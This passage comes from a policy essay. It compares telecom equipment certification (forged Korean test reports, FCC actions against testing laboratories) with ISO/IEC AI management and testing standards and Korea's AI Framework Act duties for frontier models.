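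Products already sold were harder to deal with. The companies had to prove that these met the requirements, but Hackaday's *1700 Regulatory Approvals Revoked in South Korea* (2021) found it unclear what would happen if they couldn't.

The forged reports misstated who had tested the products. This doesn't show that the products were dangerous, and many may have met every technical limit. The limits were never in dispute, and MSIT eventually acted firmly. Korean officials had failed to check the tester, relying on the name on a report without asking that laboratory whether it had written it.

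Korea's National Radio Research Agency now requires recognised laboratories to verify, every quarter, the reports that manufacturers have used under the laboratories' names, according to NIST's *Quarterly Verification of Test Reports issued by RRA Recognized Test Labs (CABs)* (2021). The Ministry of Science and ICT also planned criminal penalties for forgery, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Detects 1,700 Cases of Equipment Test Report*. The quarterly check takes little effort and should catch a report that the named laboratory never issued, but it would not stop a laboratory from confirming its own false reports.

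### An accredited laboratory that reused its data

The FCC faced that problem in 2026 with SLG-CPC Test Laboratory in Dongguan, China. An American accreditation body had accredited the laboratory to ISO/IEC 17025, and the FCC had recognised it since 2021. The laboratory had supplied test reports for about 300 applications to sell equipment in the United States.

In March 2026 the FCC's engineers asked the laboratory why its reports on different products contained identical test data. The laboratory did not dispute the finding, named 21 more products with identical reports, and blamed inadequate review by its staff. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), issued that June, tentatively counts 33 incorrect or falsified reports. The FCC considered the conduct wilful, a term that here includes careless disregard of the rules. It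 gave the laboratory 35 days to explain why it should keep its recognition.

FCC rules require accreditors to reassess a laboratory at least every two years, so at least two reassessments should have been due between 2021 and 2026. Even so, accreditors can easily fail to notice when a laboratory has the equipment and procedures but sometimes doesn't use them.

Private certifiers had also reviewed the reports before approving the products. A copied report can look normal to someone handling a single application. The copying becomes obvious only when someone compares reports on different products, which the FCC is well placed to do because certifiers send it the test data behind every approval. The FCC asked for comments on modernising its data analysis in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), which it adopted weeks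 before opening the case.

### Who owns the laboratory?

Even a laboratory that reports accurate results can be a security risk. Laboratories often see confidential details of a product months before it goes on sale. The FCC's chair, quoted in The Express Tribune, warned that Chinese laboratories could steal intellectual property or let insecure equipment into the country. Accreditation does not protect against these risks, because accreditors do not consider national security.

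In May 2025 the FCC therefore added an ownership test. It no longer recognises laboratories, certifiers or accreditation bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs (FCC, 2025). Prohibited entities include governments that the United States classes as foreign adversaries and companies on several federal security lists. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership or control, and laboratories must report any stake of 5% or more.

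The rules took effect on 8 September 2025. The same day, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition, failed to obtain it or let it expire.

A case from July 2026 shows how strict the ownership test is. SGS, a large Swiss testing company, owns 85% of a laboratory in Shenzhen through a subsidiary and appoints seven of its ten directors. A Chinese state-owned company owns the other 15% and appoints the remaining directors and the chairman. SGS's joint venture argued that this stake gave the Chinese company no real control over the laboratory. The FCC was not persuaded and began the process of withdrawing the laboratory's recognition, although it did not accuse the laboratory of any false results. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as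 an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) has the same title as the order against SLG-CPC.

The order against SLG-CPC does not allege state ownership. So the ownership rule can exclude a laboratory whose work may be sound, while one that copies results can pass. The FCC's October 2026 vote on reciprocity would exclude both, along with every honest laboratory in China, but it does nothing about a careless laboratory in a country that has an agreement with the United States. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

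The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, had asked for a narrower approach. It wanted the FCC to concentrate on testing and on products already on the market, and to investigate any certifier that approved equipment without proper tests. China's market regulator objected to a related requirement that laboratories disclose where their staff work, arguing that it was discriminatory under world trade rules. The FCC replied that the provisions in question don't cover the accreditation of laboratories. *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who expect the October decision to raise costs and disrupt supply chains.

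The FCC has also adopted some of the narrower measures. In April 2026 it set up a confidential channel for reporting violations and told its engineers to publish significant cases of non-compliance. These measures are more relevant than a ban to what went wrong at SLG-CPC. A reporting channel might also have exposed the Korean forgeries sooner.

### Catching problems after the sale

The best defence of telecom certification is that its failures can be traced. Every FCC test report identifies a laboratory and a product, and someone has to sign for the accuracy of the data. When investigators discover a false report, they can find and withdraw the approvals that depended on it. Korea traced almost 1,700 products this way from one testing company's paperwork. Someone who doubts an AI developer's unpublished internal test has no comparable records to check.

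But in both Korea and the United States, the authorities found the false reports only after approving the products. Routine surveillance probably would not have found them much sooner, because certifiers retest only a small share of the products they approve. Even in Britain, where inspectors were looking for problems, they found some in equipment that operators had already installed, and replacing it took years.

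In telecom, detecting a faulty product or an unreliable test report late is usually tolerable. A speaker that causes interference is a nuisance until someone removes it from the shops, and most products with unreliable reports probably work well enough. Late detection is more serious for a dangerous AI model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded or weapon instructions that a user has already read.

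## What have international standards bodies produced for AI, and what does an AI certificate prove?

The best-known AI certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, so it is closer to the NESAS audit of network equipment vendors than to the radio tests a phone must pass. Standards bodies have also started writing documents on how to test AI, but most are unfinished, and the main published one is an overview.

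Most of this work takes place in a joint committee of ISO and IEC called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its main documents on management, certification and testing are:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for those who certify against 42001 | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | How to design certification schemes for AI systems | Draft, August 2026 |
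| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Final draft stage from February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing systems that generate text | In development |

"TS" stands for technical specification, a step below a full international standard. ISO uses it for subjects that are still developing or on which its members can't yet agree.

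### A standard for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a shop with a chatbot. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical national edition, sets out the standard's requirements.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assesses its AI against them, and chooses measures, called "controls", to deal with the risks it finds. It must also consider how the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI could affect people and society. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The organisation must then audit itself, review the results and correct what went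 wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, suppliers and telling users about incidents. The organisation can leave some out or design its own, as long as it explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". One control is a process for reporting concerns, for which the guidance recommends anonymity or confidentiality, and protection from reprisals. This could be especially valuable at a frontier developer, where employees may know that a safety test was weak long before outsiders do.

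The one-sentence control on testing requires the organisation to define and document how it will check its AI system, and to specify criteria for using those checks. The guidance suggests covering test methods, the choice of test data and the conditions for release. If the system can't meet the criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies". Another control requires the organisation to meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but it largely decides what these are.

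In one example from the guidance on monitoring, an organisation might measure its system with an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The organisation then sets the score it expects the system to reach, because the standard doesn't supply one. A phone manufacturer, by contrast, can't choose its own limit for transmit power.

This flexibility lets the same document work for a hospital that buys scheduling software and a company that trains frontier models. But it also lets two certified companies define acceptable risk very differently.

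### Standards for testing AI

The 42119 series deals with testing directly. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published as a technical specification, explains how to apply an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers choose methods based on the risks of the particular system.

Korea's telecom research institute, ETRI, proposed the document, and one of its researchers co-edited it. ETRI describes two levels of testing that the document adds to ordinary software testing. Data quality testing looks for problems in the training data, such as errors or groups of people who are under-represented. Model testing examines whether the trained model performs acceptably in its intended setting. The document also covers more specialised tests:

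- Bias testing: whether the model gives worse results for people of a particular gender, race or age.
- Adversarial testing: whether inputs designed to deceive the model can make it malfunction.
- Drift testing: whether the model's performance gets worse over time in real use.

The work grew partly out of Korean projects on evaluating AI in medical devices. Testers of a medical device know what it is for, and it fails if it does that job badly. In frontier capability evaluations, the worry is often that the model will do very well at something its developer never intended. Part 2's adversarial tests are more relevant to safeguard evaluations, where testers also try to make a system behave in ways it shouldn't.

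As an overview, the document can give testers a shared vocabulary and procedure, but someone still has to write the individual tests and decide which results are good enough. ETRI therefore overstated when it announced that the document creates the verification and certification methods that Korea's AI Framework Act and the EU's AI Act require for higher-risk systems.

Part 3 covers ways of analysing an AI system, including mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation, according to *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Two later parts are closer to frontier AI work.

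Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI. Its scope, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, includes identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and carrying out the exercise, and reporting the findings. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the Swiss testing company SGS says it expects Part 7 to cover misuse as well as security and robustness. ETRI, whose researcher is also editing this part, gives a target completion date of December 2027.

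Even a standard way of reporting tests would be useful, because a developer that says it "red-teamed" a model could mean that a few employees typed offensive questions for an afternoon or that specialists attacked it for months.

Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers systems that generate text in reply to text prompts. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, although it was still a proposal for discussion at SC 42's April 2026 meeting. ISO lists it as an approved project with a working-group draft.

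The original proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes methods for assessing these systems as fragmented and reports that developers themselves want more standardisation. The new document would cover red teaming and benchmarks, which compare a system's answers with a target chosen in advance, and would explain the advantages and limits of each.

However, the proposal deliberately leaves out quantities. The standard would be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" and wouldn't set, for example, a minimum number of prompts. One evaluator could therefore try 100 prompts and another 100,000, and both might follow the standard. The omission is reasonable because a number that suits a customer-service chatbot may be far too low for a model that might help someone make a weapon. But the 5G test for maximum transmit power even specifies how inaccurate the laboratory's equipment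 may be. Without comparable details, two laboratories that disagree about a model will have trouble finding out why.

The proposal is also narrower than a full frontier evaluation. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes attacks such as poisoning the training data. The risks it lists include made-up answers, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Its phrase "potential for misuse" could cover help with a cyberattack. It's less clear how a standard for text-generating systems would handle an AI agent moving through a computer network.

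ETRI also plans to develop part 10, on ontology (roughly, a formal description of a field's concepts), and part 11, on AI benchmarks.

### From tests to certification schemes

Certifying AI systems requires a test and rules for who reviews the results, how long the certificate lasts and what happens when the system changes. Certifiers call these rules a "scheme". GCF and PTCRB are schemes for phones.

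ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help people design certification schemes for AI systems. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, a general standard on such schemes, and expects it to be published in late 2027. Its project manager, Susanne Kuch, co-wrote the paper about AI certifiers' lack of agreed quantities and thresholds.

ISO/IEC 42007 has reached the stage where ISO's members comment on a full draft. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, dates the draft to August 2026 and says the German consultation ends on 3 November. ISO describes it as a "high-level framework and guidance", so it won't be a ready-made scheme for frontier models or other systems.

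According to a separate proposal on BSI's website, 42007 does not define how certifiers should describe what they assess. For a phone, they mostly need to name the model and its hardware and software versions. But an AI system may have several components, and people can draw its boundaries in different places. The proposal argues that assessments won't be comparable or reproducible unless certifiers describe these boundaries consistently.

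For a frontier model, the result can depend on what counts as part of the system being tested. A capability evaluation may test the model with its safeguards removed to find out what it can do, while a safeguard evaluation has to keep them in place. An agent with internet access and hacking tools is a third configuration. If a certificate gave only the product name, a buyer wouldn't know which of these the laboratory had tested.

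### The ITU, ETSI and NIST

The telecom bodies have also worked on AI, though not mainly on frontier models. The ITU has largely been interested in using AI to run networks. Its 2019 Recommendation Y.3172, for example, is a framework for using machine learning in 5G and later networks. An operator could use it to decide where a model should get its data and which part of the network the model should control. The framework doesn't help determine whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. The resolution on AI that the ITU's member states adopted at their 2022 plenipotentiary conference in Bucharest also concerns AI's use with telecommunications.

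ETSI has published a security baseline for AI, EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the standard requires security testing before release, and organisations that operate an AI system should test it again before deployment. Testers should examine how the system responds to misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. The standard also encourages independent security testing. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this part.

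A clear duty to test before release goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves more to the organisation's discretion. But security testing mainly concerns attacks on the AI system, so a developer could protect a model well against manipulation and still sell one that is very good at hacking.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations voluntary guidance. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the framework has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, works more directly on evaluation. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. The draft offers advice on good practice but sets no requirements that a laboratory could certify a model against.

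Government testers are also writing guidance together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network with members from ten countries and regions, including the United States, Korea and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. By comparison, SC 42's April meeting was expected to include more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. The smaller network is less representative internationally, but its members probably find it easier to agree, and they do the kind of testing they are writing about.

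### Checking the certifiers

Companies that want a 42001 certificate go to private certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for these certifiers, in addition to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge of AI, such as data quality, ethics and risk. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the standard sets specific criteria for the competence of a certifier's staff because the certification market is new.

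Accreditation bodies use 42006 to assess certifiers. CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited its first 42001 certifier, BSI, in January 2026. BSI is Britain's national standards body, but it also runs a certification business. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board had already accredited at least one firm that was issuing 42001 certificates by January 2025, six months before 42006 came out.

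MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI* describes how the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, tested the certification process while 42001 was still a draft. Ernst & Young's Canadian firm acted as the certifier, and ATB Financial agreed to be the first organisation assessed. The requirements came from the draft standard and the Canadian government's questionnaire on the impact of algorithms. The council planned to launch a full programme in March 2025. The pilot was a sensible way to find out whether auditors could apply the standard, but a financial company's processes are much easier to assess than a frontier developer's.

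UKAS and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, have also formed the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium. It grew out of an accord that the Lord Mayor of London introduced in 2024. IAF (2025), the former international association of accreditation bodies, joined in June 2025 and listed aims that include advising governments and developing frameworks for certification and training. Adam Leon Smith, the consortium's chair, also lists a skills framework for AI assessors and support for mutual recognition of certificates. These would address real shortages. But many of the companies behind the consortium would earn money from AI certification, so its support for certification isn't strong evidence that certificates make AI safer.

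Some certifiers now want to assess products as well as management systems. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. Most business customers care about good performance, which is a separate question from whether the model would also be useful to a criminal.

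### One developer's certificate

On 13 January 2025, Anthropic announced that its AI management system had received a 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, an American certifier. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The announcement listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements, so a customer could easily conclude that Schellman had tested Claude.

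A 42001 audit doesn't require that. The auditor looks for evidence that the company meets the standard's requirements and follows its own rules. For the risk that a new model could help with cyberattacks, an audit might go roughly like this:

1. The auditor reads the company's risk assessment and checks that it considers foreseeable misuse.
2. The company shows its plan for testing the model and the criteria for responding. For example, it may have decided to add protections if the model completes a certain number of steps in a simulated attack.
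3. The auditor picks a recent release and asks for the records. Did competent staff carry out the test, and did they compare the result with the criteria?
4. The auditor checks that the designated managers approved the plan for dealing with the risk and accepted what remained.
5. If something went wrong, the auditor looks for evidence that the company investigated and fixed it.

An audit can catch some serious failures. The auditor should notice if the company skipped a test that its own rules required, or if nobody had the authority to respond to a bad result.

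If the company ran the test with too little computing power, a capable model could look weak, as AISI's cyber tests showed. The auditor might still find nothing wrong, because the company would have a plan, competent staff and complete records.

A very knowledgeable auditor could object, because 42001 requires methods of measurement that produce "valid results". But neither 42001 nor the published part of the 42119 series that covers AI testing in general gives a budget the auditor could insist on for simulated cyberattacks. The auditor would be setting one expert opinion against that of the company's staff, who probably know the model much better.

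A company can keep its 42001 certificate even if a valid test produces an alarming result. It may conclude that its protections are good enough, have the right managers accept the remaining risk, and release the model. It still conforms as long as the process it followed meets the standard. A 42001 certificate therefore doesn't show whether a model can assist a cyberattack.

The scope statement lists the activities the audit covered, and it can be narrow. LRQA's *ISO 42001 2023 Certificate* (2026) covers ANS Group, a British IT company, as a user of other companies' AI tools, namely Copilot and Copilot Studio. OpenAI describes a much broader scope for itself as an AI producer, including its models and its consumer and business products. Both companies can truthfully say they meet ISO/IEC 42001. Even OpenAI's wording means only that the management system covers the models, not that an auditor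 tested each one.

In its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, refers customers to the certificate for a list of covered services, so customers have to check whether the one they use is included. Anthropic lists its certificate on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and has a separate page for consumer products. Anyone relying on one of these certificates should read its scope statement before drawing conclusions from the company's logo page.

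Certificates also last much longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. They run for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. For example, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere is valid from October 2025 to October 2028 and refers to a particular version of the company's statement of applicability.

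Schellman could not have examined Claude Mythos when it issued Anthropic's certificate, because the model came later. Annual audits may have covered how Anthropic managed later releases, but the certificate was never meant to measure how well a model can attack a network. For Mythos, that evidence comes from AISI's tests, in which it completed all of the simulated attacks.

### The case for certifying the process

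Supporters of 42001 mostly don't claim that it proves a model is safe. Smith calls it a "foundational element" of trustworthy AI and describes harmonised testing as a further goal. SGS likewise presents the 42119 testing standards as a companion to 42001. On this view, a company needs good processes before anyone can rely on its tests.

Telecom offers some support for this. SLG-CPC blamed its repeated test data on inadequate review by its staff, and inspectors struggled for years to match the Huawei code they reviewed to the software in use. An AI developer could have similar trouble showing what its test results apply to if it didn't record which version of a model it had tested, which protections were on and how much computing power the model had used.

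Companies also value standards that don't dictate every step. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that it is hard to keep rigid rules such as the EU's AI Act up to date with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. This is a reasonable defence of 42001 for ordinary business use, but it is less persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities, where customers and the public may want a limit that the developer can't adjust on its own. The EU also doesn't accept 42001 as a substitute for the European standards being written for its AI Act.

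The main problem is how people use the certificate. CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark" and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Because they all hold it, the certificate can't help a customer choose between them, as with the NESAS audit, but it may help a customer avoid a supplier with no system for managing AI.

A government or large customer could get more out of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit by specifying some of what the standard leaves open. It could require the audit's scope to include the developer's most capable models, and set out which evaluations to run and which results require stronger protections. The auditor would then check the developer against outside requirements instead of the developer's own. But the government or customer would first need to know what a good frontier evaluation involves, and the auditor would need enough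 skill to judge whether the developer's evaluations were adequate.

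## What does Korea's AI Framework Act require of frontier models, and what does it leave to certification?

Korea's AI Framework Act doesn't require a frontier model to hold a certificate or pass a particular test. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, watch for incidents and report on what it has done to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act. MSIT is also the ministry that revoked almost 1,700 equipment approvals after the forged test reports. The Act encourages certification for a different group of systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and health care.

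The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The president signed the Enforcement Decree, which fills in many of the details, the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Ministerial notices rank below the decree, and guidelines below the notices, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. The frontier threshold is in the decree and much of the practical advice is in a guideline, so the government can change both without amending the Act.

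### Two tracks

The act defines high-impact AI as a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The areas listed in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add areas by decree, but IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, notes that the ministry chose not to.

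In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, translates the Act's main articles and criticises many of them. In his translation, Article 33 requires a provider to check whether its AI is high-impact and lets it ask the ministry for confirmation. Article 34 then requires plans for managing risk and protecting users, human oversight, records, and an explanation of the system's results where technically feasible. Article 35 asks the provider to "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before offering the product.

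Article 32, on frontier systems, applies whatever customers use the system for.

| | Frontier systems | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 32 | 33 to 35 |
| What brings a system in | Training compute, advanced technology and potential harm | Use in a listed area and potential harm |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records |
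| Report to the ministry | Required | Not routinely required |
| Certificate | Not required | Voluntary, but encouraged |

Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a single system can fall under both. An example might be a frontier model that approves or refuses bank loans by itself.

The high-impact category, for which the Act encourages certification, is smaller than the list suggests. The ministry's guideline mostly excludes systems that leave real decisions to a person. According to Park, the ministry said that few existing uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at "Level 4" or above, which need no human driver in at least some conditions. The decree also exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products and some other systems from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

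### What the Act says about standards and certificates

Article 12 gives Korea's AI Safety Institute its legal basis. The institute's tasks include research on evaluation methods, work on standards and help with the safety duties in Article 32. Article 12 doesn't give the institute the power to approve or reject a model.

Article 14 lets the ministry support the writing of AI standards, publish them and recommend that companies follow them, but a recommended standard remains voluntary.

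Article 30, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) titles "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in English, lets the ministry support schemes that other organisations run voluntarily, for example by funding research or training specialists. Providers of high-impact AI should try to get their systems verified or certified beforehand, and public bodies that want to use high-impact AI should give priority to verified or certified systems. Under Article 35, products with an impact assessment get a similar preference.

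A company can therefore sell an uncertified triage system to hospitals, but it may lose a public hospital's business to a certified competitor. Similar pressure from buyers made mobile operators' certification schemes work. This pressure is much weaker for frontier models, because their developers have millions of other customers, and a Korean public body that insisted on a certificate might have to do without the best model.

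TTA and other Korean bodies offer AI certificates, but Article 32 gives them no legal effect for frontier models. It has no equivalent of the clause in Article 34 under which a company that has taken equivalent measures, as the decree defines them, counts as having met its duties for high-impact AI. A developer could include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its report as evidence of good management, but it would still have to carry out the risk assessment.

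According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, asked the Korean government in October 2025 to keep outside certification and verification voluntary. The government paid attention to such requests partly because it wanted to avoid a trade dispute with the United States and keep access to American technology.

### Which models does Article 32 cover?

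The decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them, as 김 explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026):

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, counted cumulatively.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

An "operation" here is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 of these a second and manages 40% of that in practice. The time needed on a single chip is:

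10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or almost 8,000 years

With 100,000 such chips it would take about 29 days.

The threshold is a total number of operations, but both IAPP and the Stimson Center describe it as operations per second. Reaching that rate would take 250 billion of the chips in the example, so no system would be covered.

A developer can also estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb is:

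operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. This rule leaves out some later stages of training, which can also need a lot of computing power. Outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters or tokens, so the ministry will mostly depend on the developer's records.

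No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park's article appeared in 2026. Park cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside projections, which Park calls speculative. More capable models have come out since, but a model's capability doesn't show how much computing power was used to train it.

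These estimates settle only the first condition. The other two have no numerical thresholds, so a developer could accept that its model passed 10^26 and still argue that the potential harm wasn't broad or serious enough. We can say only that a few American models probably meet all three.

Article 36 also matters because the models concerned are foreign. It requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can contact, if the company meets any of several conditions, such as total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won or an average of a million Korean users over the last quarter of the year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, advises companies to check their compliance before launching in Korea.

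### What a frontier developer has to do

The first paragraph of Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI system's life cycle, and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The second requires the developer to submit the results to the minister. The third requires the minister to publish specific methods for meeting these requirements.

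The AI Safety Institute drafted the accompanying AI Safety Assurance Guideline, and the ministry published it with ETRI, which houses the institute. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's package includes ways to measure training compute from hardware logs, and good practices for monitoring, red teaming and handling incidents. Park describes the guideline's requirements as rigorous but broad and ambiguous.

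For the risk that a new model could help with cyberattacks, compliance might look like this:

1. The developer adds up the training compute and decides whether the other two conditions apply.
2. It identifies cyberattacks as a risk and tests the model, perhaps on a simulated network.
3. It judges whether the risk is acceptable and adds protections if it isn't.
4. After release, it watches for misuse and investigates incidents.
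5. It sends the minister an account of the risk assessment and the monitoring system.

For the second and third steps, Article 32 doesn't provide the test case and limit that a phone manufacturer would have. It doesn't specify which network to simulate, how much computing power to give the model or how far the model may get before the developer has to respond. The developer therefore sets the test, runs it and decides what to do about the result, and the article doesn't require an independent check before release.

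The ministry could probably change much of this without a new law. Article 32(3) already requires the minister to specify how developers should carry out their duties. A notice under that provision could require developers to report the computing budget behind every capability evaluation. It might even name particular tests, although a developer could object that the Act lets the minister specify only methods, not a pass mark.

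### Investigations and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected breaches, including breaches of the frontier duties in Article 32, and order a company to stop or correct them. Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer can be fined for neglecting its Article 32 duties only if it then disobeys the ministry's order.

A $20,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. An order could matter much more, especially if it disrupted a popular service. It is less clear that the ministry could use an order to keep a model off the Korean market, because the Act doesn't require approval before release. The ministry therefore also lacks its strongest sanction from telecom, which was revoking an approval.

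In an announcement about the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT also promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. Park reports that the ministry will investigate only serious matters during this period, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The duties have applied since January 2026, but a developer that submitted a poor report in the first year would have faced little risk of a fine or an investigation.

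### The law's telecom ancestry

Park traces some of the Act's oddities to MSIT's history. Reorganisations between 2008 and 2017 formed the ministry by combining a science ministry with the Ministry of Information and Communication, which regulated telecom carriers. The government gave AI policy to the part of MSIT that came from the carrier regulator, which Park compares to putting the FCC in charge of AI.

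The old communications ministry began as a postal agency and kept expanding. It extended telecom law to internet providers and then to digital platforms by stretching the legal category of "value-added" telecommunications services. Park sees the AI Framework Act as the next step in this expansion, and argues that MSIT chose a law covering every industry partly to gain jurisdiction from other ministries. Park acknowledges that the ministry was also under public pressure to act quickly.

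Telecom law protects a carrier's customers, including businesses, because the carrier may control a network they can't do without. The AI Framework Act similarly protects "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. But an AI system may harm someone who was never a customer.

Park gives the example of hiring software that a developer makes, a reseller sells to a company, and the company uses to reject a job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's interpretation of the Korean Act, the developer and the reseller have duties that protect the hiring company. The Korean Act covers the applicant, an "affected person", only through a duty to make an effort to carry out an impact assessment. The ministry's guideline also recommends considering affected people, but Park thinks this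 adds to the confusion.

At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a related gap. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans and not AI, so the Act doesn't apply and it needn't tell applicants about the software (김, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but didn't claim that it was correct.

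Park argues convincingly that the law protects the wrong people, but less convincingly that the ministry's history of regulating telecoms is to blame. Park also cites drafting mistakes, legislators with little technical background, and the ministry's wish to spare ordinary businesses from new duties. A ministry that had never regulated a telephone company might have done the same. Park says only that giving the job to a carrier regulator "might have" made the confusion worse.

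Park was also involved in the events. According to the article, Park advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later chaired the group whose draft became a prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. On the other hand, the ministry helped fund the research, so Park had some reason to be gentler.

The argument applies less to frontier models, because Article 32 doesn't mention users and the decree's third condition concerns harm to people in general. Park agrees that the ministry changed little for frontier models when it wrote the detailed rules. The ministry had decades of experience with type approval, recognised laboratories and revocation in telecom, but it used strikingly little of this for frontier models and asked their developers for a report instead.

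### The case for a light law

The ministry defends the law as deliberately light. When the Act took effect, Digital Today reported the ministry's claim that it had followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", keeping duties and penalties for AI companies low while supporting the industry. Most of the Act is about promoting AI, with provisions on subjects such as data, start-ups and data centres.

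Korean officials also presented the frontier duties as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The claim holds only if it is limited to national laws, since California's law on frontier AI had taken effect three weeks earlier.

Korea's position in the AI race explains some of the caution. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow down, arguing that a leading country can moderate its pace but that slowing down is quite different for a country still catching up (박, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, 2026). He also said that AI needs brakes that work. If no Korean model passes the threshold, Article 32 does not affect Korean developers for now, though it would if the government's plans for stronger Korean models succeeded.

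### Is computing power the right trigger?

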